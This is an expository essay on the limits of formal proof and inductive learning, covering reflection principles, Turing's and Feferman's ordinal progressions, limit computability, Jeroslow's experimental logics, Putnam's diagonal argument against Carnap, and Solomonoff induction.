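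Let PA₁ be PA plus everything that uniform reflection on PA provides. A program can list the axioms of PA₁, so Gödel's theorems apply to PA₁ too. Let C₁(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 from PA₁". If PA₁ is consistent, it does not prove "for every x, C₁(x)", although even PA proves each of C₁(0), C₁(1), C₁(2) and so on by calculation. PA cannot prove that it proves them all, because PA₁ would then prove its own consistency by reflection. The ω-rule requires only that a proof of each instance exists. Reflection requires a proof in PA that they all exist, which keeps it computable but also leaves it incomplete.

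### Turing's sequences of theories

Reflecting on PA₁ gives PA₂, then PA₃ and so on. All these theories together form PA_ω, and reflecting on that gives PA_(ω+1). The subscripts are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The ordinal ω comes after all of 0, 1, 2, ..., followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω + ω, ω² and far beyond. The idea goes back to Turing's 1938 Princeton dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (published in 1939), in which he wanted to avoid the effects of Gödel's theorem as far as possible.

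The new axioms of PA_(ω+1) have to mention PA_ω, so stating them requires a program that lists the axioms of PA_ω. An ordinal notation provides one. A notation for ω is essentially a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and later notations are built from earlier ones. Many programs print the same sequence, but they lead to differently worded axioms.

Turing proved that for every true universal statement, there is a notation for ω + 1 whose theory proves the statement, even if each step adds only the claim that the previous theory is consistent. In *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, Aaronson explains the result in terms of machines. If a machine runs forever, some theory at stage ω + 1 proves that it does. This includes D, the program built to defeat a given rule.

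The proof depends on a trick, so this is less of a way around the earlier limits than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that the trick works even without ordinals. Suppose a program prints the axioms of PA while checking Goldbach's conjecture, and adds 0 = 1 to the list if it finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the program prints exactly the axioms of PA. But PA can prove that if the conjecture is false, the printed list is inconsistent. So PA plus the axiom "the list that this program prints is consistent" proves Goldbach's conjecture.

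The same trick is hidden in Turing's notation for ω. A program prints 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. If it finds one, it then prints a notation for the stage immediately after the limit of its own sequence. It can refer to its own sequence by Kleene's recursion theorem, as D does. If the conjecture were false, PA_ω would therefore include PA_(ω+1), which has the consistency of PA_ω as an axiom. PA_ω would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. All this can be proved in PA, so PA_(ω+1) proves Goldbach's conjecture from its axiom that PA_ω is consistent.

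However, to know that this axiom is true, one has to know that the program will print 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, which means knowing that the conjecture is true. Turing wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value", and pointed out that anyone who proved Fermat's last theorem by this method would already be assuming the theorem by accepting the notation.

A computer cannot avoid the problem by trying every candidate notation, because some candidates lead to inconsistent theories. One such candidate is a program whose first output is the stage after its own limit. Turing had hoped to confine all the non-mechanical steps in a proof to recognising notations. His theorem does this for universal statements, but recognising the notation can be as hard as the original problem.

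Turing also hoped to measure the depth of a theorem by the first ordinal at which it becomes provable. This measure fails too, because every true universal statement is provable by stage ω + 1 with a suitable notation. He showed that for almost any reasonable system of notations, the theories cannot be complete if what they prove depends only on the ordinal and not on how it is written.

### Infinite proofs that a program can write

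Another approach, the restricted ω-rule, keeps the infinitely many premises of the ω-rule but requires a program to produce their proofs. One may infer "for every x, φ(x)" from a program that outputs a proof of φ(n) for each n. These proofs may contain such programs too. The whole proof is infinite, but the program's text is a finite description of it.

Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the restricted rule still yields every truth of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger point out in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that Kurt Schütte had published a stronger result in 1956, using a simpler class of programs, and that this result remains largely unknown.

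Schütte's method works backwards from the sentence to be proved. At "for every x", it opens a branch for each number. At "there is a y", it tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until one works. For the Collatz conjecture, this produces one branch for each starting number x, and each branch tries longer paths until one reaches 1. The branch for 6 ends at y = 8, after the path 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The branch for 27 ends at y = 111.

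If the Collatz conjecture is true, every branch of the tree ends and the tree is a correct proof of the conjecture. Otherwise, some branch goes on forever. The same program generates the tree in either case, and anyone can write it in a few lines without knowing whether the conjecture is true. So if the conjecture is true, a proof in this sense is easy to write down but not easy to recognise as a proof.

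Checking an ordinary proof is a routine calculation, but checking one that uses the restricted rule means showing that *every* path through an infinite tree ends, which is a claim about all infinite sequences of numbers. Frittaion proves that the set of correct proofs is Π¹₁-complete, which places it above the entire arithmetical hierarchy. So although a computer can write proofs using the restricted rule, even a device that could answer every question of arithmetic could not recognise all the correct ones.

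### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that his sequences would also prove every true Π2 sentence. In 1962 Solomon Feferman refuted this, but he showed that a stronger kind of reflection proves much more than Turing had conjectured.

Turing's steps used local reflection, which adds "if the theory proves F, then F" for each single sentence F. PA together with all true universal statements proves every axiom added this way. If the earlier theory proves F, then F was already provable, and the new axiom follows from it. If it does not, "no number codes a proof of F" is a true universal statement, and it implies the new axiom. But PA and all true universal statements together do not prove every true Π2 sentence, because the set of sentences they prove is Σ2 and the set of true Π2 sentences is not.

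Feferman proved that if each step adds uniform reflection, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage, and no stage later than ω^(ω^(ω+1)) is needed. Pakhomov and colleagues have since lowered this bound. Stage ω + 1 is enough for every true Π1 sentence, ω² + 1 for every true Π3 sentence, ω³ + 1 for every true Π5 sentence, and so on.

Pakhomov and colleagues also give a shorter proof of the theorem, in which reflection imitates the ω-rule. They take Schütte's tree for a sentence and assign each point a stage, with premises always at earlier stages than their conclusions. Suppose that "for every x, θ(x)" is at some point in the tree, with premises θ(0), θ(1), θ(2) and so on. PA can prove that each θ(n) is provable at an earlier stage, and uniform reflection then gives the universal statement. Continuing this way through the tree leads to the original sentence.

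The construction also works for a false sentence. The tree then has a branch that never ends, so the "stages" descend forever instead of forming an ordinal, and the resulting theory proves the false sentence. To trust the theory, one must know that the stages form an ordinal, which for this tree is equivalent to the sentence being true. The uncomputable step is now the choice of notation instead of the rule of inference.

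Fixing a single path through the notations would settle which ones to use. Feferman showed that along some paths, uniform reflection proves every truth of arithmetic. But according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

In 1960, Georg Kreisel proposed a stricter policy that allows a move to a new stage only after an already accepted theory has proved that stage's notation genuine. This removes the need for outside knowledge about notations. It also lets a program list everything the accepted theories prove, so if those theories are true, they again leave some true universal statement unproved.

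## What can a rule achieve if it may withdraw its conclusions?

A rule that may withdraw its answers can do much better on universal statements than a proof system, which never withdraws a theorem. The program that answers yes until it finds a counterexample, and no from then on, changes its answer at most once on any universal statement of arithmetic, and the answer it settles on is always correct.

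The program D halts once a rule accepts "D never halts". D does not defeat this one-retraction rule, because the rule changes its answer to "no" when it detects that D has halted.

In *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, Godziszewski argues that anyone who trusts mathematical proof should also accept rules that may withdraw their conclusions. A program that searches for a proof of a sentence in effect answers "not provable" until it finds one, and "provable" from then on. Its answer changes at most once, and in general nobody can compute in advance when. He reasons that if a method that may switch once from no to yes is sound, then so is one that may switch once from yes to no, and so is any method whose answers always eventually stop changing.

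The parallel is exact for final answers. But someone who finds a proof knows the search is over, while someone who applies the one-retraction rule to a true universal statement never gets such a signal.

### Confidence that grows with checking

The rule has a numerical version. After n checks without a counterexample, it gives the statement a credence, or degree of belief, of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1023/1024 after ten checks. Like the earlier formula 1 − 1/(n + 2), this approaches 1 as n grows, but faster. After a counterexample, the credence is 0.

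The drawback is that a false statement can keep a credence near 1 for longer than any computable bound. Pólya's conjecture passes more than 906 million checks before it fails, which raises its credence to a decimal that begins with over 272 million nines. More generally, no computable function bounds the first counterexamples, so for any computable function f, some false statement passes its first f(L) checks, where L is its length, and reaches a credence of at least 1 − 2^(−f(L)).

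Any program whose credences tend to 1 on every true universal statement will also, at some point, give credence above 0.99 to each of infinitely many false ones, so raising the credences more slowly does not solve the problem. The credences also need not be coherent with one another, and coherence is a much harder requirement to meet.

### Limit computability

In *Trial and error predicates and the solution to a problem of Mostowski* (1965), Hilary Putnam asked how the notion of a decision procedure changes if the procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times. E. Mark Gold studied the same idea in that issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

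Procedures that may withdraw their answers decide exactly the limit computable sets. A set is limit computable if a single program, given any number x, answers yes or no at every stage t and eventually settles on the right answer to whether x is in the set. For a limit computable function, the program guesses the function's value at x instead.

A short program that may revise its answers can converge to every value of the busy beaver function BB, which outgrows all computable functions. At stage t, the program runs every n-rule machine for t steps and reports the length of the longest run that has halted. For n = 5, its report is final from stage 47,176,870 onward.

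The limit lemma states that the limit computable sets are exactly the Δ2 sets. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* credits it to Joseph Shoenfield, who published a paper on the subject in 1959. The proof that every limit computable set is Δ2 is short. If a program's answers to whether x is in A always settle on the correct one, then "x is in A" is equivalent to "there is a stage after which every answer is yes", which is Σ2. It is also equivalent to "for every stage there is a later one at which the answer is yes", which is Π2.

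For the other half, suppose that A has both kinds of definition. Then there are checkable relations R and S such that

- x is in A exactly when there is an a such that R(x, a, b) holds for every b, and
- x is not in A exactly when there is an a such that S(x, a, b) holds for every b.

For a given x, the program lists the universal conjectures "R(x, 0, b) for every b", "S(x, 0, b) for every b", "R(x, 1, b) for every b" and so on. At every stage it picks the first one with no known counterexample, and answers yes if that conjecture concerns R and no if it concerns S. Some conjecture on the list is true. The program eventually finds a counterexample to every conjecture before the first true one, so it settles on the first true one, which gives the right answer about x. This is the one-retraction rule applied to a list of hypotheses. The number of retractions is finite for each x, but there need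 not be a computable bound on it.

Suppose a program assumes that each universal statement is true until it finds a counterexample. If it judges a combination of k such statements, built with "and", "or" and "not", it changes its answer at most k times. For "exactly one of A and B is true", where A and B are universal, the program first assumes both are true, so it answers no. If it finds a counterexample to A, it switches to yes, and if it then finds one to B, it switches back to no.

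Conversely, Putnam's "k-trial" procedures, which change their answer at most k times on any input, can decide only such combinations. The first answer is computable, and the final answer matches it exactly when the number of changes is even. For each j from 1 to k, "there are at least j changes" is a Σ1 sentence, the negation of a universal one, and the truth values of these k sentences determine the number of changes.

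### Does the guarantee presuppose a fixed meaning?

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) doubt that learning in the limit can justify inferring a general rule from examples. They draw on Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, which considers someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. The record of their sums fits both addition and "quus", an operation that agrees with addition below 57 and gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. Kripke's sceptic holds that nothing in the record determines which of the two the person meant by "plus".

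Barman and colleagues grant that a universal claim can be learned with one change of hypothesis. But they object that this assumes the claim's terms keep the same meaning as one checks more cases, which is what the sceptic disputes.

The objection does not affect the mathematics. In "for every x, φ(x)", φ is given as a program that determines the result for every number, including those nobody has checked. The sceptic is asking how a learner came to use this program in the first place, rather than another that agrees with it on every case so far. The answer has to come from something other than the one-retraction rule.

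Their appendix also misstates the limit lemma. It says that a set is limit computable exactly when one program can list its members and another can list its non-members. That condition describes the computable sets. The set of true universal statements is limit computable by the one-retraction rule, but no program lists its members.

In one experiment, Barman and colleagues described the one-retraction rule to a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and asked it whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The description improved the model's accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Every sequence was finite, so a complete scan would have settled each question. The experiment therefore tested how reliably the model carries out a procedure, not what the procedure can achieve in the limit.

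### A sentence that no revisable rule gets right

The Collatz conjecture is a Π2 sentence, and a rule for it cannot rely on finding a counterexample. A program can take the starting numbers in order, follow each path one step per stage, and answer yes only at the stages where a path reaches 1. For the starting number 27, it answers no 110 times and then yes. If the conjecture is false, the program eventually comes to a path that never reaches 1 and answers no from then on. If the conjecture is true, the program answers both yes and no infinitely often, so it never settles on either.

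For this one conjecture, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" is a program that gets it right. The interesting question is whether a single program can settle correctly on *every* Π2 sentence. To see that it cannot, let M be any program that takes a sentence and a stage and answers yes or no. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence Q that PA proves equivalent to

"for every t there is an s ≥ t such that M answers no to Q at stage s".

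In short, Q is equivalent to "M answers no to Q infinitely often". M's answers must follow one of three patterns:

- M eventually always answers yes. Then it answers no only finitely often, so Q is false and M has settled on the wrong answer.
- M eventually always answers no. Then it answers no infinitely often, so Q is true and M has again settled on the wrong answer.
- M keeps switching forever. Then it answers no infinitely often, so Q is true, but M never settles.

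The program described for Collatz, adapted to Π2 sentences in general, follows the third pattern. It keeps finding more stages at which it answered no to Q, and answers yes each time it finds one.

The argument assumes only that M is computable. A programmer can build the right answer to Q into a new program, but that program has a different sentence in place of Q. D acts on a single verdict, which a revisable rule can then correct, whereas the truth of Q depends on M's whole infinite run of answers. Expressing this takes both "for every" and "there is". No universal statement could play Q's role, because the one-retraction rule eventually settles on the right answer for every one.

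### Experimental logics

A program that revises its beliefs sentence by sentence is not yet a theory, because it need not accept what follows from its beliefs. Robert Jeroslow's *Experimental logics and Δ⁰₂-theories* (1975) dealt with systems that change their axioms, and even their rules of reasoning, as time goes on. In an experimental logic, a computer can check whether the system accepts a given justification for a given sentence at a given stage. A sentence is

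- *recurring* if the system accepts it at infinitely many stages, and
- *stable* if, from some stage on, the system always accepts it on the same justification.

The system is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable. Petr Hájek's *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (1977) uses a simpler definition without justifications and relates these notions to the arithmetical hierarchy. The sets of recurring sentences are exactly the Π2 sets, the sets of stable sentences are the Σ2 sets, and convergent systems yield the Δ2 sets.

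Jeroslow proved that if a convergent experimental logic is consistent, contains PA and accepts all logical consequences of its theorems, then some true universal statement is not among its theorems. This result does not apply to the one-retraction rule, which converges on every true universal statement, because the rule draws no conclusions from the statements it accepts.

A proof along the lines of Godziszewski's shows the role of logical consequence. Suppose that such a system T proves every true universal statement. Then it also proves every true Σ2 sentence "there is an x such that for every y, ψ(x, y)", because some number n makes "for every y, ψ(n, y)" true, and T proves this universal statement. Let J be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the Σ2 sentence "from some stage on, T never accepts J".

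Suppose T is convergent and proves every true Σ2 sentence, and let J be the Σ2 sentence "T accepts J only finitely often". If J were not a theorem of T, then T would accept it only finitely often, because T is convergent. J would then be true, so T would prove it, which is a contradiction. J is therefore a theorem, and from some stage on T always accepts it. That fact is also a true Σ2 sentence, so T proves it. But it implies that J is false, so T proves both J and its negation. A consistent, convergent T therefore fails to prove some true Σ2 sentence, and hence some true universal statement.

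PA together with all true universal statements is therefore not the theory of any convergent system. The problem appears in a system that accepts a sentence whenever it can derive it from PA and universal statements with no known counterexample. It accepts "there are only finitely many twin primes" from the premise that there are none above 100. When it finds 101 and 103, it accepts the same sentence from the premise that there are none above 103, until it finds 107 and 109. If there are infinitely many twin primes, the system eventually rejects each of these premises but goes on accepting the false conclusion forever, because there is always a new premise that implies it.

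Godziszewski shows that adding to PA only the universal statements it leaves undecided gives the same theory. He concludes that undecidable sentences "are not algorithmically learnable", and offers this to explain why people find them hard. But his theorem only supports the claim that the *consequences* of these sentences are not learnable. The undecided universal statements themselves are learnable with one retraction, because a program can assume that a statement is undecided until it finds a proof of it or of its negation.

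A convergent system can even decide every sentence of arithmetic. It goes through the sentences in order, adding each one if it is consistent with PA and the sentences already added, and adding its negation otherwise. Consistency is a universal statement, so the system can assume it and retract the assumption if it finds a contradiction. Its decision about each sentence eventually stops changing, and the result is a complete and consistent Δ2 theory.

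Salehi and Seraji (2015) point out in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* that, by Jeroslow's theorem, no such theory contains every true universal statement. Since the theory is complete, it proves the negation of each one it lacks, which implies that a counterexample exists when none does. For example, if the first sentence on the list is "PA is inconsistent", the program keeps it forever because that sentence is consistent with PA.

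### Gödel's theorems for theories that retract

J. Barkley Rosser refined Gödel's first theorem to show that consistency is enough for incompleteness when a program can list a theory's theorems. Consistency is not enough when the theory may retract theorems, and the complete Δ2 theories are counterexamples. Salehi and Seraji instead assume that the theory proves nothing false. They prove that if such a theory contains PA and has a Σn set of axioms, it fails to prove some true Πn sentence. The case n = 1 is Gödel's theorem, and the case n = 2 covers theories whose axioms are the stable sentences of a revising system.

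Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems*, starts from the fact that mathematicians make mistakes and correct them. In his model, a program prints a stream of sentences, each marked plus (assert) or minus (withdraw). The system is stably consistent if the sentences it asserts and never later withdraws are consistent with one another.

*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (Savelyev, 2022) states the results in terms of F, the set of these lasting sentences. It mainly assumes that F is 1-consistent, which means that F is consistent and never proves "there is an m such that φ(m)", for a checkable φ, while refuting each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. For example, the theory "PA plus 'PA is inconsistent'" is consistent but not 1-consistent. If F includes PA and is 1-consistent, there is a true sentence α that F does not prove. Under a similar but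 stronger condition, F does not refute α either. One can construct α from the program that prints the stream.

The proof builds the one-retraction rule into the theory. Let F⁺ be the system that asserts everything in F, asserts each universal statement until a counterexample appears, and draws all the logical consequences. In the limit, F⁺ contains every true universal statement. If F⁺ were inconsistent, F would refute the conjunction of finitely many true universal statements. This conjunction is equivalent to a single true universal statement, so F would prove that the single statement has a counterexample while also proving each of its instances. That cannot happen if F is 1-consistent, so in that case F⁺ is consistent.

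Let α be the sentence Q for the process F⁺, so that α is equivalent to "F⁺ does not settle on α". If F proved α, then F⁺ would settle on α from some stage m onward. "F⁺ accepts α at every stage from m on" would then be a true universal statement, so F⁺ would contain it. But this statement implies that α is false, so F⁺ would be inconsistent, which is impossible if F is 1-consistent. Since α is a Π2 sentence, this argument does not rule out that F itself contains every true universal statement.

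PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if F is 1-consistent, then α". F therefore cannot prove its own 1-consistency. Savelyev presents this as the first extension of Gödel's second theorem to systems whose theorems no program can list, although *Godel's Second Incompleteness Theorem for Definable Theories* (2016) had already addressed the second theorem for a wider class of theories.

An example from Solomon Feferman (1960) shows that the theorem would fail if 1-consistency were replaced with plain consistency. Suppose a system asserts the axioms of PA one after another, and withdraws the n-th axiom if it ever finds a contradiction among the first n. Since PA is consistent, the system never withdraws anything, and its lasting axioms are exactly those of PA. Yet PA proves that the lasting axioms are consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and if the last of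 these were the n-th, the system would have found the contradiction and withdrawn that axiom. But PA cannot prove that the system never withdraws anything. *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (Kaså, 2017) examines how such systems bear on the debate about whether a mechanical reasoner could know its own consistency.

Savelyev applies his theorems to human mathematics. Gödel argued that either the mathematical mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that the mind can never solve. His argument concerned an idealised mathematician who makes no errors. But if idealising means keeping only the assertions that a fallible, computable process never withdraws, there may be no program that can list them, in which case Savelyev's version of Gödel's theorem applies but the original does not. If the sentences on which mathematicians reach a lasting consensus include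 PA, then either no computable process of assertion and withdrawal produces them, or they are not 1-consistent, or they leave some true sentence of arithmetic unproved.

He finds it "rather inconceivable" that they are not 1-consistent, because human knowledge "appears to converge on truth". But no finite stretch of history can confirm this, because a process that has stopped revising its conclusions can have the same record so far as one that will revise them later.

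## Can a computable prediction rule learn every computable regularity?

No computable prediction rule can learn every computable regularity. For any such rule, a short program can print an infinite sequence that the rule predicts no better than coin tossing. But if a program can list a family of regularities, a single computable rule can learn all of them.

The universal statements here are about data instead of arithmetic. An instrument prints a stream of zeros and ones, and a prediction rule gives the probability that the next digit is 1, given the digits so far. A computable regularity is an infinite sequence that some program prints, such as the one with a 1 at every prime-numbered position and a 0 everywhere else. The claim that the stream follows a regularity is a universal statement: for every n, the n-th digit of the stream is the n-th digit the program prints. An observer can check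 each instance only after the instrument has printed that digit.

### Putnam's argument against Carnap

Rudolf Carnap wanted an inductive logic, a formula for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no formula could do this job. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs the argument from two conditions:

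- *Learning*: if the stream follows a computable regularity, the probability of the correct next digit eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
- *Computability*: a program can compute the rule's probabilities.

Putnam justified the learning condition by arguing that scientists would sooner or later notice any computable pattern, so a formal account of their reasoning should too. The computability condition is needed because a rule nobody could carry out, even with unlimited time, is hardly a method.

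The two conditions are incompatible. Given any computable rule, a program can build a *diagonal sequence* one digit at a time. At each step, it runs the rule on the digits so far to compute the probability that the next digit is 1. If this probability is at most 1/2, the program prints 1, and otherwise it prints 0. The rule therefore never gives the actual next digit a probability above 1/2. Since a program generates the sequence, the sequence is computable, and the rule fails the learning condition.

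The program D, which halts if a rule accepts "D never halts", needed a copy of its own text because the rule's input was a sentence about D. Here the rule's input is only digits, so the program that prints them does not have to refer to itself.

### Laplace's rule

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the next digit is 1 with probability (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of digits so far + 2). Before any digits this is 1/2, so the diagonal sequence starts with 1. The probability of another 1 is then 2/3, so the next digit is 0. After 1, 0 the probability of a 1 is 2/4, so the next digit is 1. The sequence continues to alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

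Laplace's rule gives the first ten digits of the alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, ... the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7, 1/2, 4/9, 1/2 and 5/11. Their product is 1/2772. A fair coin gives the same ten digits a probability of 1/1024, so the rule does worse than a coin on a very simple pattern. After a million alternating digits, it still gives the next 1 a probability of 1/2, because it counts the 1s and ignores their order.

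Laplace's rule gives zero probability to "every digit is 1" for reasons unrelated to diagonal sequences. The rule easily meets the learning condition on a stream of 1s, and moving half of the prior probability to "every digit is 1" removes the zero.

A regularity with a positive prior meets the learning condition. If its prior is c, the product of the probabilities that the rule gives to its successive digits never falls below c, so those probabilities must tend to 1. A regularity with prior zero can also meet the condition, as the stream of 1s shows. Putnam's argument shows that the next-digit predictions fail on the diagonal sequence, which is therefore a stronger result than showing that some regularity has prior zero.

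### Carnap's reply

Carnap answered that the systems he had published did not put individuals in any order, so Putnam's sequences did not arise in them. He agreed that inductive logic would eventually have to deal with order, but thought it would then need to recognise only "laws of finite span", under which each digit depends on a fixed number of digits immediately before it. He replied that "no physicist would seriously consider" a law like the one in Putnam's example, the hypothesis that the prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish such a law if it were true, and that any adequate account of those methods would have to do the same.

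Taking order into account is not enough. Suppose a rule applies Laplace's formula separately to the digits that follow a 1 and the digits that follow a 0. It learns the alternating pattern quickly, giving the correct next digit probability 5/6 after ten digits. But its diagonal sequence is 1, 1, 0 followed by 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated forever. From the fifth digit on, each digit is the opposite of the one two places earlier. A rule that looks back two places can learn this pattern, but that rule has a different diagonal sequence.

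Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span avoids Putnam's argument, at least for deterministic laws. A program can list all deterministic laws of finite span, and a single computable rule can learn every law on such a list. The disagreement is then about whether an inductive logic may ignore patterns that no such law describes, such as the pattern of the primes.

### A law that stays improbable

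Gaifman and Snir proved a stronger result in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982). They add a predicate P for the data to the language of arithmetic, so that P(n) can mean "the n-th digit is 1". They call a probability *dogmatic* to the extent that it assigns 0 to consistent sentences, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

Let Pr be a computable probability and k a positive whole number. The theorem provides a computable property A of numbers with the following feature. Let ψ(n) be the statement "P(n) if and only if A(n)". Then for every m,

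Pr(ψ(m) given ψ(0), ψ(1), ..., ψ(m − 1)) < 1/2 + 1/k,

provided the evidence ψ(0), ..., ψ(m − 1) has positive probability. With k = 100, the next instance of the law "for every n, ψ(n)" stays below 0.51 even after a million instances without exception. The probability of the first m instances together is less than (1/2 + 1/k)ᵐ. For k = 100, this is already below 6 × 10⁻³⁰ after a hundred instances. It shrinks to 0 whenever k is above 2, so the law has prior zero.

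The proof builds a diagonal sequence using approximate probabilities. A program can compute a real number to any accuracy and still be unable to tell whether it is exactly 1/2 or slightly more. The program that builds the sequence therefore computes the probability of P(m), given the digits so far, only to within 1/(2k).

- If the estimate is below 1/2 + 1/(2k), the program makes the next digit 1, whose true probability is below 1/2 + 1/k.
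- Otherwise the true probability of a 1 is at least 1/2. The program makes the next digit 0, whose probability is then at most 1/2.

Gaifman and Snir credit Putnam with the idea but note that his construction proves less. Putnam's original construction continues a simple pattern until the rule gives the next instance a probability above 1/2, and then breaks the pattern. It does this without computing the rule's probabilities exactly. The rule is wrong infinitely often but may predict well in between, whereas on Gaifman and Snir's sequence it never predicts well if k is large.

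The theorem shows that no computable probability satisfies the convergence rule for all computable regularities. Under that rule, the probability of a true universal statement tends to 1 as its instances accumulate. The result does not depend on nonstandard numbers, because Gaifman and Snir interpret arithmetic in the ordinary numbers throughout and require every probability to satisfy the Gaifman condition. They count a probability as computable if a program can compute its values for combinations of statements about particular digits. The program need not compute the remaining probabilities, including those of universal statements, which follow as limits.

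### One prior for any list of laws

Gaifman and Snir also proved that if a single program can print the n-th digit of law number m, for all m and n, then some computable prior gives every one of these laws a positive probability.

One such prior gives probability 1/2 to fair coin tosses, 1/4 to law 0, 1/8 to law 1, and so on. To compute the probability of a finite record, a program compares the record with the laws one by one. It can stop once the total prior probability of the remaining laws is smaller than the allowed error.

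This prior also limits how often the rule can be wrong. Law m has prior 2^−(m+2). Whenever the rule gives the correct digit a probability of at most 1/2, the probability it assigns to the record so far falls by at least half. If the stream follows law m, that probability never falls below 2^−(m+2), so the rule can make at most m + 2 such predictions. For law 98, the limit is a hundred, however long the stream runs.

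The list can include every sequence whose n-th digit some program prints within 1,000,000 × 2ⁿ steps. To produce the list, a program goes through all programs and enters a 0 wherever one exceeds the time limit. The resulting rule learns the prime-number pattern and any other regularity of moderate difficulty. It still has a diagonal sequence, but no program can print that sequence within the time limit. With a longer limit, the rule fails only on sequences that are even harder to compute.

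No program can list every computable law and nothing else. If one could, another program could print the sequence whose n-th digit is the opposite of the n-th digit of law n. This sequence would be computable, yet it would differ from every law on the list.

It is easy to list all programs, but some stop producing digits, and a rule that waited for the next digit from one of these would never make a prediction. Removing them requires knowing which programs print a digit at every position. "For every n there is a number of steps after which this program has printed its n-th digit" is a Π2 sentence, and even a computable rule that can revise its answers cannot eventually settle on the correct answer for every sentence of this form.

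### Does the problem lie in using probabilities?

Putnam believed the fault lay in Carnap's approach and that the hypothetico-deductive method could avoid it. Scientists using this method keep a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed, and predict with the first one that fits all the data. If anyone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, they eventually adopt it and never give it up. Putnam wrote that if Carnap's programme could succeed, science could in principle be "done by a moron (or an electronic computer)", but he thought scientific theories were indispensable for prediction.

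Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour objected in 1994 that this method's success depends on where the hypotheses come from. If a program supplies them, the whole method is computable, and another program can print the opposite of each prediction. No program can supply every computable law. Sterkenburg adds that a Bayesian given the same hypotheses could assign each a positive weight as it arrived and learn just as much. Putnam recognised that any method whose predictions depend only on the data either is uncomputable or misses some law.

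So the argument does not favour one style of inference over another. Putnam's method would have an advantage only if people could invent hypotheses that no program could produce, and if Bayesians had no access to them. Sterkenburg asks how anyone would know that human invention is uncomputable.

### Solomonoff and Levin's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed an induction system meant to be at least as good as any other, and Leonid Levin later made the idea rigorous. The system uses a universal machine, which can run any program. The machine reads its input one bit at a time and prints digits that it cannot erase. Let Q(x) be the probability that its output begins with the string x when the input bits are fair coin tosses.

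Suppose a 20-bit input makes the machine print 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. A random input begins with those 20 bits with probability 2⁻²⁰, so Q gives every initial stretch of the alternating sequence at least that probability. By the halving argument, the corresponding rule gives the correct digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times. Every computable regularity has a finite program, so the same argument shows that the rule satisfies the learning condition for all of them. If a computable chance process generates the stream instead, the rule's predictions converge to the true chances with probability 1.

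Q avoids Putnam's argument because it is not computable. Some inputs make the machine stop printing forever, and no program can always distinguish them from inputs that only cause a long pause. A program can only approximate Q(x) from below. It runs the machine on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and raises its estimate each time it finds a new input that produces x. The estimate converges to Q(x), but no program can compute in general how close it is. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called *semicomputable*. Since the output may end after x, Q(x0) + Q(x1) can be less than Q(x), so Q is a "semi-measure" and not a probability.

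Allowing machines to stop printing solves the listing problem, because a program can list all such machines, and therefore all semicomputable semi-measures. A suitable weighted mixture of everything on the list is also semicomputable, so it is on the list too. Reversing the n-th digit of the n-th sequence no longer produces a contradiction, because that digit may not exist.

### Where the diagonal argument returns

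A prediction, however, requires the ratio Q(x1)/Q(x). As a program improves its estimates of both numbers, the ratio of the estimates can go up or down. Sterkenburg uses Putnam's original construction to show that these predictions are not semicomputable.

Suppose a program could approximate the rule's predictions from below. It could then look for a number of 1s after which the probability of another 1 exceeds 1/2. It would find one, because "all 1s" is a computable regularity and the rule learns it. The program then adds a 0, continues with 1s until the probability of another 1 again exceeds 1/2, adds another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the rule gives each of those 0s a probability below 1/2, which contradicts the premise that it learns every computable sequence. So no program can approximate the predictions from below. They are only limit computable, which means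 that a program's approximations converge to them but need not get closer at each step.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes two possible meanings of "universal". A *reliable* rule predicts well on every computable stream, which is enough only if nature is computable. An *optimal* rule predicts about as well as any method people could use, whatever the stream. This requires only that those methods be computable, which is a more plausible assumption.

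Mixtures are optimal in this sense with respect to the rules they combine. A prediction's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that came up, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and 1/4 gives 2 bits. If a rule has weight w in a mixture, the mixture's total loss on any stream exceeds that rule's total loss by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a rule with weight 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits.

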